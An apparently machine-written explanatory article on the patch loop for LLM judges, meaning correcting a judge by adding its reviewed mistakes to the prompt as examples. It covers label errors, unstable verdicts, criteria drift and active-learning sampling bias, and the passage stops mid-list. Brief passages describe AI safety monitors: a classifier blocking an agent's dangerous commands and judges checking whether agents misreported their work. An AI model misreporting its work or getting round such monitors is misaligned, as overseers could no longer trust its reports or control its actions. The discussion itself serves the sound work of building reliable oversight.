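# Correcting LLM judges by adding their own mistakes to the prompt as examples

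## LLM judges and the practice of correcting them with examples

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a lot of text, that continues a given text, called the prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to give a verdict on another text, such as allow or block, or pass or fail. The prompt usually contains a written policy or grading rubric and the item to judge. Sometimes it also contains a few earlier items with their correct verdicts, which are called prompt examples, few-shot examples, or demonstrations.

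Suppose a forum's policy forbids threats and an LLM judge wrongly blocks the message "this heat is going to kill me". A moderator overrules it, and somebody pastes the message into the prompt with the verdict "allow". A single change like this, made to the prompt in response to an observed mistake, is a patch. It takes a minute and needs no retraining, and people add more examples as they find more mistakes. Several companies now sell this routine as a product feature, but its effect on a judge after ten or fifty rounds is much less well documented. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related practices, such as rewriting a judge's instructions or retraining older kinds of classifier, and few published experiments test many rounds of adding examples.

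### Where judges work

The use of LLMs as judges took shape in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared LLM verdicts on chatbot answers with human preferences. They found that capable models could grade at scale but had systematic biases, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). Grading the output of other models is still a main use of LLM judges. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes judges used at Meta to help decide which code changes written by AI agents reach a human reviewer, because no automatic test can check most of those changes.

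LLM judges also moderate content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. Developers train a conventional safety classifier on thousands of labelled examples instead of giving it the policy, so they have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI conceded that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models, and that reasoning over every post is slow and expensive. Other judges monitor AI agents at work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, of 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937, while human testers stopped 143.

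A judge's good record on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judge models, found that a model's rank could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to the next. Operators therefore have to check a judge on their own material, and those checks produce the corrections.

### Two kinds of mistake, and a running example

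A judge that blocks or allows content can over-block, meaning it blocks what the policy allows (a false positive), or under-block, meaning it allows what the policy forbids (a false negative). *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) calls these errors over-moderation and under-moderation and describes content moderation as a balancing act between them. The balance depends on the threshold, meaning how strong the evidence of a violation must be before the judge blocks. Raising the threshold reduces over-blocking but usually increases under-blocking. In a judge that outputs a single word, the wording of the policy and the choice of examples together set the threshold, which is never stated as a number.

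Suppose a judge processes 10,000 messages a day, 200 of them harmful. It catches 170 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones.

| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Harmless | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful messages that the judge blocks (170 of 200, or 85%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks (294 of 9,800, or 3%). The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful (2%).

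Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (170 + 9,506) / 10,000 = 96.76%. That sounds good until one notices that a judge which allowed everything would score 98%. Precision is more informative here. It is the share of blocked messages that really are harmful: 170 of 464, or about 37%. Nearly two out of three blocks are wrong, even though the judge errs on only 3% of harmless messages, because there are 49 harmless messages for every harmful one. With $b$ for the base rate and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

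$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot b}{\text{TPR}\cdot b + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-b)}.$$

If half the messages were harmful, the same judge with the same two rates would have a precision of 96.6%.

The judge gets 15% of harmful messages wrong and only 3% of harmless ones. But harmful messages are so rare that 294 of its 324 mistakes a day, or 91%, are over-blocks. Anyone who reviews the day's mistakes will see almost ten over-blocks for each miss and may well conclude that the judge is too strict, even though it is more likely to miss a given harmful message than to block a given harmless one.

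These figures are invented, but not far from what researchers measure. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Four current models, given the platform's full policy, reached a precision between 0.31 and 0.55 on those posts and a recall between 0.58 and 0.67. The judge in the example has a typical precision, then, and a rather better recall. (With only about 27 unsafe posts in the sample, each one moves recall by nearly four points, so the recall figures are rough.)

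### What a prompt example does to a model with fixed weights

Adding an example to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It can change the model's output, because the output depends on the whole prompt. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) defines in-context learning as the ability to learn new tasks from examples in the input without any parameter updates.

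Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out one way to describe what happens inside. A transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer mixes information from the rest of the prompt into the list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the current piece of text. A small neural network then processes that vector, and its first step is to multiply it by a weight matrix $W$. Call the attention layer's output $a$ when the example is missing from the prompt and $a+\delta$ when it is there. With the example in place, the network computes $W(a+\delta)$. Now take the example out and change the weights instead, by

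$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\|a\|^{2}}.$$

Because $a^{T}a = \|a\|^{2}$, the result is $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta$, the same as before. In this simplified block, adding an example has exactly the same effect as a small edit to the weights, although the stored weights don't change.

Both $a$ and $\delta$ depend on the message under review, so an example added to correct a judge amounts to a different edit for each message. The algebra holds for any added text, including an example with the wrong verdict, so it shows how an example can alter the computation but not whether the verdicts improve. Dherin and colleagues ran their experiments on transformers that learn simple linear functions. Innocenti and Achour, who extended the result to more realistic blocks, also tested theirs on linear regression. Neither result predicts which of a moderation judge's verdicts will change.

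Mazzoni and Failla (2026) review experiments on what models pick up from examples in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They note that examples can help even when some are mislabeled, because they also convey the format of the answer, the kind of input to expect and the possible verdicts. They distinguish task recognition, where the examples only identify a task the model already knows, from task learning, where the model learns from the examples which inputs get which label. A patch presumably needs task learning, because the judge already knows that its job is to allow or block, and the operator wants it to learn to allow a kind of message it would have blocked.

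Examples in the prompt can substantially change a judge's decisions. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the full policy in the prompt of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, with examples of past moderation decisions, its recall on random posts rose from 0.67 to 0.92 and its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. The judge blocked many more posts, although its weights were the same in both runs. The examples were ten typical posts for each kind of violation plus ten safe ones. They weren't chosen because the model had got them wrong, so this is evidence about prompt examples in general rather than about correcting a judge with its own mistakes.

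### The patch loop

The patch loop turns the single correction into a routine:

1. Run the judge on a batch of messages.
2. Have people review its verdicts and correct the wrong ones.
3. Insert some of the corrected messages, with the right verdicts, into the prompt as examples.
4. Run the patched judge on the next batch, and go back to step 2.

LangSmith, LangChain's product for testing and monitoring LLM applications, has offered almost exactly this since June 2024. *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024) describes the process. The judge scores an application's outputs, and users who disagree with a score can correct it and add an explanation. LangSmith stores each correction as a few-shot example and includes the stored examples in the judge's prompt the next time it runs. Chase, writing for LangChain, presented this as a way to avoid prompt engineering and said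 that the judge becomes more aligned with human preferences over time. The announcement gave no measurements to support the claim about alignment, and it described no step for checking whether a new example had made other verdicts worse.

Later versions of the routine put more emphasis on measurement. LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge* has teams track the judge's agreement with people as they add corrections. Databricks' *Align judges with humans* recommends having at least ten human-assessed cases before starting. The annotation tool Potato runs the whole cycle with one command. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment* explains that the command adds a few corrected cases to the prompt, runs the judge again and reports agreement before and after. When the judge scores a case that is among the corrections, Potato leaves that correction out of the prompt so that the judge isn't given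 the answer.

The idea of using a judge's disagreements with people to improve it is older than these features. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* described a procedure for refining a moderation policy with GPT-4. Policy experts wrote the policy and used it to label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then read the policy and labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, looked for ambiguity in the policy and clarified it. They repeated these steps until they were satisfied with the policy. OpenAI said this cut the policy revision cycle from months to hours.

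In OpenAI's procedure, the experts rewrote the policy and kept the golden set outside the prompt as a test. A disagreement could therefore reveal a flaw in the policy as easily as a mistake by GPT-4. In the patch loop, the operator adds every disagreement to the prompt as an example with the human's verdict, which makes it easy to miss that the policy may be at fault.

Many teams mix the two approaches. Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, describes a typical case in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* on hamel.dev. The judge graded database queries that an AI assistant had written for the software company Honeycomb, and its prompt included examples with critiques by a Honeycomb expert. Husain sent the expert spreadsheets of the judge's verdicts and used the replies to revise the prompt. After three rounds, the judge and the expert agreed more than 90%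 of the time. About half the queries in that dataset were bad, but Husain warns that raw agreement is misleading when one class is much rarer than the other. For example, a judge that blocked none of the 10,000 messages above would score well over 90%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a much longer effort, in which researchers and an AI agent revised a judge's prompt about 50 times against human reviews. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so the effect of most single revisions would have been hard to tell from noise. This too was general prompt revision rather than the steady addition of examples.

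In the running example, the third step of the loop can skew the prompt's label balance, meaning the share of examples with each verdict. If the operator draws 20 of the day's 324 mistakes at random and pastes them in, about 18 will carry the verdict "allow", because harmful messages are rare. The judge is weaker on harmful messages, missing 15% of them, but only about two of the examples will cover those misses.

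Over many rounds, the loop can converge, overfit, drift or oscillate. It converges if each round turns up fewer mistakes, until new patches hardly change any verdicts. It overfits if the judge gets the patched cases and close copies of them right but does no better on fresh messages. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on automated prompt revision, Wahi (2026) considers this danger greater for added examples than for added instructions, because a model can simply copy an example. The loop drifts if the patches gradually move the judge's standard in one direction. Shahidi and colleagues try to prevent this in their own loop, where a model rewrites the judge's instructions and must pair every new reason to fail a code change with a reason to pass one. The loop oscillates if a batch of "allow" examples fixes over-blocking but lets more harm through, and the "block" examples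 added in response make the judge over-block again.

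## Checking that a disagreement is the judge's mistake

A disagreement can arise in five ways. An operator who runs the patch loop treats them all as the judge's mistake, but only the first directly warrants a patch.

| What happened | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made an error | The judge keeps blocking "this heat is going to kill me" | Consider the message for the prompt |
| The human label is wrong | A tired reviewer marks an obvious joke as a threat | Correct the label and leave the prompt alone |
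| The policy leaves the case open | "Somebody should teach him a lesson" may or may not count as a threat | Have the policy's owner decide, and clarify the policy |
| The verdict is unstable | The judge blocks a message on one run and allows it on the next | Run the judge several more times before deciding |
| Context is missing | The reviewer read the whole thread, the judge only one line of it | Give the judge the thread, or keep the message out of the prompt |

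Researchers have mostly studied these disagreements in LLM judges and annotators that nobody was patching. Their findings should largely apply to patched judges too, because the problem arises before the first patch.

### Label errors among apparent mistakes

Suppose reviewers label all 10,000 messages in the running example and get 2% of them wrong, independently of the judge. The judge is wrong on 324 messages. The reviewers label about 318 of those correctly, so these disagreements are real judge mistakes. But the reviewers also mislabel 2% of the 9,676 messages that the judge got right, which adds about 194 disagreements. Although only 2% of the labels are wrong, label errors account for 38% of the roughly 511 disagreements.

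With $e$ for the judge's error rate and $h$ for the reviewers', the share of disagreements that are label errors is

$$\frac{h(1-e)}{h(1-e)+e(1-h)}.$$

The share of disagreements caused by label errors rises as the judge improves. If patches cut the judge's error rate from 3.24% to 1%, two thirds of the remaining disagreements would be label errors. An operator who kept patching at that point would mostly be adding wrong examples. Label noise can also keep mistake-driven learning from converging.

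About 190 of the 194 label errors are harmless messages that the judge allowed and a reviewer marked "block". The reviewers correctly catch only about 29 messages that the judge wrongly allowed. So 87% of the apparent under-blocks are label errors, compared with about 1% of the apparent over-blocks. Adding the apparent under-blocks to the prompt would mostly teach the judge to block harmless messages.

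Real reviewers' errors are less uniform than this. Few would mark "see you at lunch" as a threat, and their errors probably cluster on hard messages, where the judge errs too. (If both make the same error, they agree, and nobody notices.) The 38% is therefore an illustration, but measured shares are roughly similar. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of a group of LLMs with the original labels of four factual-consistency datasets. Two of the researchers relabelled the disputed cases without seeing either answer. Their results imply that the original label was wrong in 28% of the disagreements on one dataset and 62% on another. In disagreements where the LLMs were more than 95% confident, the label was wrong over two thirds of the time. The label therefore most needs checking when the judge was confident, even though those apparent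 mistakes look like the best candidates for a patch.

How often the judge is right in a disagreement depends heavily on the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people re-examine cases in which two judge models had both contradicted a benchmark's label. On HaluEval, a test of spotting unsupported answers, they sided with the judges in 24 of 26 cases. On JudgeBench, where the correct answer is hard to work out, they sided with the judges in one of 15 cases and with the label in four, and couldn't decide the other ten. So two judges contradicting a label is a reason to recheck it, but not to overturn it automatically.

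A weaker classifier makes more real mistakes, so they make up a larger share of its disagreements with the labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a small classifier that got about 13% of its test items wrong. Only 11% of those errors fell on items whose label a second, independent labeller disputed.

For safety judgements, the error rate may be higher than 2%. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, they matched the original label on only 72.5% of them. Some of the mismatches must be cases on which careful people differ, rather than labelling errors.

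### One wrong verdict in the prompt

Some wrong labels will get past any check. Mazzoni and Failla noted that examples can help even when some are mislabeled, so a few bad ones may do little harm. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) measured the harm directly in a Google study, *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*. They collected 40,000 comments that Google's raters had judged to break one of four policies, 10,000 per policy, and another 10,000 that broke none. They asked two PaLM 2 models, one smaller and one larger, whether each comment broke a given policy.

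The researchers first put five hand-picked examples in the prompt. They then replaced these with retrieved examples, which were the three past violations and two past harmless comments closest in meaning to the comment under review, each with the raters' verdict. Finally, they flipped the verdict on one of the five retrieved examples, chosen at random. The larger model's accuracy on three of the policies was as follows.

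| Policy | Hand-picked | Retrieved | Retrieved, one verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 90.3% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Harassment | 86.2% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| Election misinformation | 98.7% | 98.2% | 94.0% |

One wrong verdict in five lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 4.2 points. On election misinformation, the model's error rate more than tripled, from 1.8% to 6%. The largest drop that Thomas and colleagues report is 7.2 points, for the smaller model on the same policy, but that is relative to the hand-picked examples. Switching from those to retrieved examples with correct verdicts had already lowered that model's accuracy by 5 points, so the flipped verdict accounts for only about 2.2.

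The examples in this experiment were not patches, because they weren't chosen for being cases the judge had got wrong. The flipped example also always closely resembled the comment under review, which presumably made it most harmful. In a fixed list of patches, a wrong example is in the prompt for every message but resembles few of them. The models are from 2023, and newer ones may handle wrong examples better. Even so, if 38% of the verdicts in a pool are wrong, nearly two in every five examples drawn from it would be wrong, about twice the share in the experiment.

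### Open policies and missing context

Sometimes neither the judge nor the reviewer is wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did classification tasks from 14 political science studies themselves and gave 13 LLMs the same tasks with the same written instructions. Recent LLMs agreed with the three humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and they disagreed most on the texts that also divided the humans. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement both among the humans and between humans and LLMs. So if two careful reviewers disagree about a message, the policy is probably at fault. Adding the message as an example with one reviewer's verdict would commit the judge to that reviewer's reading before anyone had decided what the policy should be.

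A judge's verdict can depend heavily on the policy's wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave safety judges a strict and a lenient version of the same policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. Their sample contained far more ambiguous cases than usual, so fewer verdicts would change in everyday traffic. But an ambiguous case has no correct verdict until someone decides how strict the policy should be.

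Clearer wording won't resolve every disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by ambiguous policies from those caused by differences in values. A policy's owner can fix an ambiguity by rewriting a sentence, but a difference in values requires deliberation about whose view should prevail. The two are hard to separate in practice, because clarifying a policy often means taking a side on values.

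Missing context looks like ambiguity but needs a different remedy. Thomas and colleagues rechecked 500 of the Google labels using only the comment text, whereas the original raters had also seen the surrounding page. They could not reach a verdict on 15% of the comments that the raters had labelled harmless. One was "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which might be a call for violence or a remark about a video game. If the judge sees only the text, adding this comment to its prompt with the verdict "allow" may teach it that calls to shoot something are acceptable, because the example doesn't include the reason for the verdict.

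### Verdicts that change on a rerun

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Weng and colleagues ran each case three times at temperature zero, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs of verdicts disagreed, depending on the model. At those rates, two runs over the 10,000 messages in the running example would differ on 70 to 680 of them, compared with the judge's 324 mistakes in total. The lower end is more plausible because ordinary traffic is easier than the test cases.

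The instability is concentrated in a minority of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers that were deliberately close in quality, judging each pair 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority, but the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was steadier when judging whether AI agents had misreported their work, giving the same verdict on all eight runs in 91.1% of 774 cases.

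Unstable verdicts make useless patches look effective. Suppose the judge blocks a harmless message on 30% of runs. After one such block, the operator adds the message to the prompt as an example and runs the judge again. Even if this patch does nothing, there's a 70% chance that the judge allows the message and the operator counts it as fixed. Running the judge five more times before patching would help, because it would block this message all five times only 0.24% of the time. The original verdict shouldn't count as one of the five, since the message was reviewed only because that verdict was wrong.

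### Criteria drift

The reviewer's standard can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar et al. (2024) studied nine industry practitioners as they used EvalGen, a tool that generates automatic checks and selects those that best match a user's grades. The participants graded outputs from an LLM that had extracted entity names from 100 tweets. Two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Others wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output.

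The researchers call this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out the criteria by grading. Several participants realized they needed to change earlier grades. Another instead twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades.

For a patched judge, this makes the earliest corrections the least trustworthy. They record a standard that the reviewer may give up within the hour, and in the prompt they go on influencing verdicts next to later examples that contradict them. One participant in the study proposed putting graded outputs into the evaluator's prompt as examples, which could have locked in exactly those early grades. It would be safer to grade a few dozen cases before patching anything, then regrade the first ones without looking at the old answers. (One participant thought that everyone should have to look at 20 outputs before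 choosing criteria.)

This was a small study with sessions of about an hour, and participants could set their own criteria. A moderator with a written policy has less room to drift. But standards also shift over longer periods. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated the same idea 0.44 points higher in a second wave than in the first. Fitting an LLM evaluator to the first wave's ratings seemed to improve the ideas it selected, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for this drift.

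### Appeals, complaints and samples

Having people review every message would take too much work, so many corrections start with an appeal from an author whose message was blocked. In the running example, the judge blocks 464 messages a day, 294 of them wrongly. Appeals can't reveal the 30 harmful messages that the judge let through, because authors appeal only when their messages are blocked. Successful appeals therefore produce only "allow" examples, which skews the prompt's label balance. The number of appeals is also a poor measure of progress, since a judge that allowed everything would lead to none.

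Users can report harmful messages that the judge missed, but only if someone sees the message, recognizes the harm and takes the time to report it. Many reports are also mistaken, and Thomas and colleagues mention noisy user reports as an example of a review queue filled mostly with harmless content. When a judge checks an AI agent's commands, there may be no one else who sees the commands and could report the harmful ones.

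To find out how often the judge under-blocks, the operator has to sample the messages the judge allowed. This is slow because only 30 of the 9,536 allowed messages are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 contains about three, and finding 20 takes a sample of roughly 6,400. With a 2% labelling error, the reviewers would also mark about 20 harmless messages in every 1,000 as harmful, so without a second check these errors would far outnumber the real misses.

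### A routine for checking corrections

An operator can run the following checks before any correction becomes a prompt example.

1. **Get a second, blind label.** Another reviewer sees the message, the policy and whatever context the judge had, but not the judge's verdict or the first label. Besides "allow" and "block", the reviewer can answer "either is defensible" or "not enough context". A few undisputed messages in the batch keep the reviewer from assuming that the judge was wrong every time. A third person settles any split between the two labels.
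2. **Run the unpatched judge five more times.** If it is wrong every time, the mistake is worth patching. If the verdicts vary, the operator records how often each one came up, so that a later test of the patch has something to be compared with.
3. **Write down the reason.** One sentence should name the part of the policy that decides the case. If nobody can write it, the policy probably leaves the case open.

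The second label does the most to remove label errors from the apparent under-blocks. If the second reviewer also errs independently on 2% of messages, the 190 harmless messages wrongly marked "block" shrink to about four, while about 29 of the real misses remain. Label errors then make up 12% of the apparent under-blocks, down from 87%, and the second reviewer has to read only the 511 disputed messages and a few controls. But two reviewers who misread the policy in the same way will still confirm each other's errors. The blinding matters because, as Thomas and colleagues warn, seeing an LLM's verdict can bias human raters towards agreeing with it.

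The written reasons take little effort. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 20 records on which a person and an LLM had disagreed about an agent's permissions, and logged a one-sentence reason for each decision. It judged the human label wrong in 10 cases and the LLM wrong in eight, and called two ambiguous. Oesterling and colleagues caution that people's explanations often don't reflect how they decided. The reasons are still useful because a colleague can check them against the policy, and when the policy or the reviewer's standard changes, the operator can find the examples that depended on the old one.

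## Choosing which mistakes to put in the prompt

After an operator removes the label errors and unclear cases, far more mistakes usually remain than anyone would want in a prompt. The judge in the running example makes 324 a day. Researchers have studied a similar choice since the 1990s under the name active learning. They ask which cases people should label from a large unlabelled pool, on a limited budget, to teach a classifier the most.

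In theory, choosing examples well can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, considers points on a line that are negative to the left of an unknown cut-off and positive to the right. Locating the cut-off to within a millionth of the data takes about a million labels if the points are chosen at random, but about 20 if the learner always asks about the middle of the stretch that could still contain the cut-off.

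Three strategies recur in this literature:

- Uncertainty sampling picks the cases on which the classifier is least sure.
- Diversity sampling picks cases that differ from one another and together cover the pool.
- Similarity sampling picks cases that resemble the inputs the classifier will have to judge.

Adding a judge's mistakes to its prompt most resembles uncertainty sampling, because judges are both less certain and more often wrong on hard messages. But a judge can be uncertain about a message and still judge it correctly, and it can also be wrong on every run. The operator also knows the correct verdict before choosing a case, while an active learner has to choose cases before getting their labels.

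### How a pool of mistakes misleads

Choosing cases cleverly causes sampling bias, meaning that the chosen cases no longer resemble the data. Dasgupta's main example uses abstract points, but it works just as well with forum messages. The messages lie on a line, ordered by how violent their wording is. From mildest to most violent, the groups are harmless messages (45%), veiled threats in polite language (5%), violent-sounding messages (5%) and open threats (45%). The milder half of the violent-sounding group are jokes, and the rest are threats. The classifier can only choose a cut-off and block everything beyond it.

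The best cut-off lies just before the veiled threats and misclassifies only the jokes, which are 2.5% of all messages. But if a learner starts with a few random messages, they will probably all come from the two big groups, and its first cut-off will fall somewhere between those groups, among the violent-sounding messages. It then requests labels for the messages closest to that cut-off, which are all in the same group, and keeps sampling from that group indefinitely. It ends up separating the jokes from the threats perfectly but allowing every veiled threat, for an error of 5%. More labels don't help, because the learner classifies the veiled threats as harmless with high confidence and so never requests labels for them.

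Relying on appeals gives the patch loop the same blind spot. Reviewing a random sample of all verdicts fixes this, but a pool of only the judge's mistakes is still misleading. Every blocked message in the pool is harmless, because the 170 harmful messages that the judge rightly blocks each day are not mistakes. Anyone who learned from the pool alone would conclude that messages that look like threats are harmless.

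The standard way to correct this bias in trained classifiers is to give more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) uses this method. Suppose the operator puts 20 of the 324 mistakes and 20 of the 9,676 correct verdicts into the prompt. Each correct verdict should then count about 30 times as much as each mistake. A prompt has no setting for such weights, and repeating each correct verdict 30 times would hardly be equivalent.

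*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) offers a remedy that is easier to apply here. The method groups similar cases and draws random cases from each group. It then splits groups with mixed labels further and mostly leaves a group alone once its labels agree. Even a group that the classifier is sure about gets a few random checks, which would reveal the veiled threats.

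They also describe how the method can waste effort. If two groups are equally large, but one has 5% of its labels in the minority and the other has 50%, the method draws ten times as many cases from the second group. If that group stays mixed however finely one divides it, those labels are wasted, while a few more from the first group might have removed its errors entirely.

### Mistakes that no example will fix

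Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this kind of waste on a large scale. They trained five models on four datasets of questions about images and compared eight active learning methods for choosing the training questions. None reliably beat random choice. The methods kept picking questions that the models couldn't learn to answer, such as those that required reading a sign or knowing what a symbol stood for. These questions made up 25–30% of the data. The researchers call them collective outliers because they came in groups rather than singly. After the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning became up to two or three times as efficient as random choice.

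These were trained models, but a prompted judge has unlearnable cases too. If the verdict on a message depends on a thread that isn't in the judge's prompt, no number of examples will help. Such cases make up a growing share of the pool as patches fix the others. If 50 of the 324 mistakes (15%) are of this kind, and patches reduce the other 274 to 100, the 50 become a third of what remains. An operator who keeps finding the same kind of mistake after adding several examples of it should probably stop and look for the cause.

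### Testing the strategies on prompt examples

*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) tested the three strategies for choosing prompt examples. The researchers used 15 GPT and OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 15 classification tasks (a few on hate speech) and nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Each prompt held 16 examples. For diversity, the researchers sorted the pool into 16 clusters and took one example from each. For similarity, they gave each test input its own prompt, with the 16 examples closest to it in meaning. For uncertainty, they took the examples whose text the model was worst at predicting.

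Similar examples clearly worked best, and diverse ones usually came second. With similar examples, the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) did better on average than GPT-NeoX (20 billion) did with random ones. Uncertain examples did worst in the main results, below random ones, though the paper's introduction puts them slightly above random. The ranking also depended on the measure, with similar examples best on F1, which combines precision and recall, and diverse ones best on plain accuracy.

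These results are mostly of historical interest because the models are tiny by current standards, and the largest GPT model among them did better with the most uncertain examples than with the least uncertain. "Uncertain" also meant that the text was hard to predict, not that the verdict was in doubt. "This heat is going to kill me" is easy to predict, yet the judge gets it wrong. The poor results for uncertain examples are therefore weak evidence about how well mistakes would work. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) lists uncertainty-aware active learning among the methods that gave models a smoother boundary between labels.

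Other methods directly measure how unsure the model is of its answer. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes one that tries each candidate example with the input and keeps those that leave the model least unsure. This takes a separate model run for every candidate, so 324 candidates and 10,000 messages a day would require 3.24 million daily runs. Because the method scores each candidate separately, it can also fill the prompt with near-duplicates.

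Gao (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, came closer to testing patches. On three text classification tasks, the best examples were similar to the input, had earlier fooled the model, and lay near the boundary between the labels that the model was torn between. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) breaks down the gain in F1 over choosing by similarity alone:

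| Condition added to similarity | Total gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| The choice takes account of which labels the model wavers between on the input | 1.5% |
| The model also misclassified the example | 2.2% |
| The model's answer on the example was also one of those labels | 2.6% |

Past mistakes made better examples than other similar cases, but using them accounted for only 0.7 of the 2.6 gain. The method also chose new examples for every input, which a fixed list of patches can't do. Mistakes are specific to one model, so its successor may need a different set of examples.

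A more recent design shows the model its own wrong answers. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images. The method stores each past mistake with both the wrong and the right answer. For a new question, it first gets the model's answer without any examples, then looks up mistakes in which the model wrongly gave a similar answer. It adds these mistakes, labeled as tricky, to some ordinary similar examples. The ordinary examples would be especially important for a judge with only two verdicts. Whenever the judge was about to block, the method would show it messages it had wrongly blocked. Without ordinary examples to balance them, these would discourage every block, including the 37% that are right.

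### Typical and similar examples on Bluesky

In the Bluesky study, which tested models from 2025 and 2026, similar examples did worst. Majumdar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing ten past moderation decisions for each of nine kinds of violation: at random, by how typical they were (closeness to the average post of that kind), and by similarity to the post under review. Every prompt also contained ten safe posts. The table shows the results for ten models combined on the 1,000 random posts. The last column applies the precision formula with 2.7% of posts unsafe and assumes that the models catch all of them, so real precision at these rates would be lower.

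| Examples | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 13.6% | 17% |
| Random | 17.2% | 14% |
| Most similar | 28.7% | 9% |

Majumdar and colleagues report actual precision and recall only for the three strongest models, and only with typical examples in the prompt. Precision was 0.53 and recall 0.67 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.27 and 0.88 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 0.31 and 0.92 for Gemma 4. The table shows averages, but the models differed greatly. The older Gemma 3 flagged 28% of the random posts with typical examples and 55% with similar ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below 6% whichever examples it got.

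The pool of examples is a likely reason why similarity helped in 2023 and hurt here. Margatina and colleagues drew their similar examples from ordinary labelled datasets, where a close match could carry any label. On Bluesky, the unsafe examples were posts that the platform had flagged, and the safe ones came from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities. A crude but harmless joke will closely resemble some posts flagged as rude and hardly any posts by a university, so the closest matches were nearly always labelled unsafe. Wrong "rude" verdicts rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models were matching superficial words and visual cues. Some of the unsafe labels were also doubtful, as the researchers judged about 16% of a sample of flagged posts to be harmless.

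A pool of over-blocks has the opposite imbalance, since it consists of threatening-looking messages marked "allow". If examples that resembled flagged posts made these models flag harmless ones, examples that resemble wrongly blocked messages may well make a judge allow real threats. This is an inference, because the study didn't use any of the models' own mistakes as examples.

### Letting the judge find its own hard cases

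Human corrections are expensive, and it would be convenient if the judge could find the cases worth learning from without them. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, tried this with GPT-4.1 as a judge that picks the better of two answers to a question about an image. Their method works in three steps:

1. The judge compares the two answers twice, in both orders.
2. If its choice depends on the order, the method counts the case as hard. It sets the other cases aside with their verdicts unchanged.
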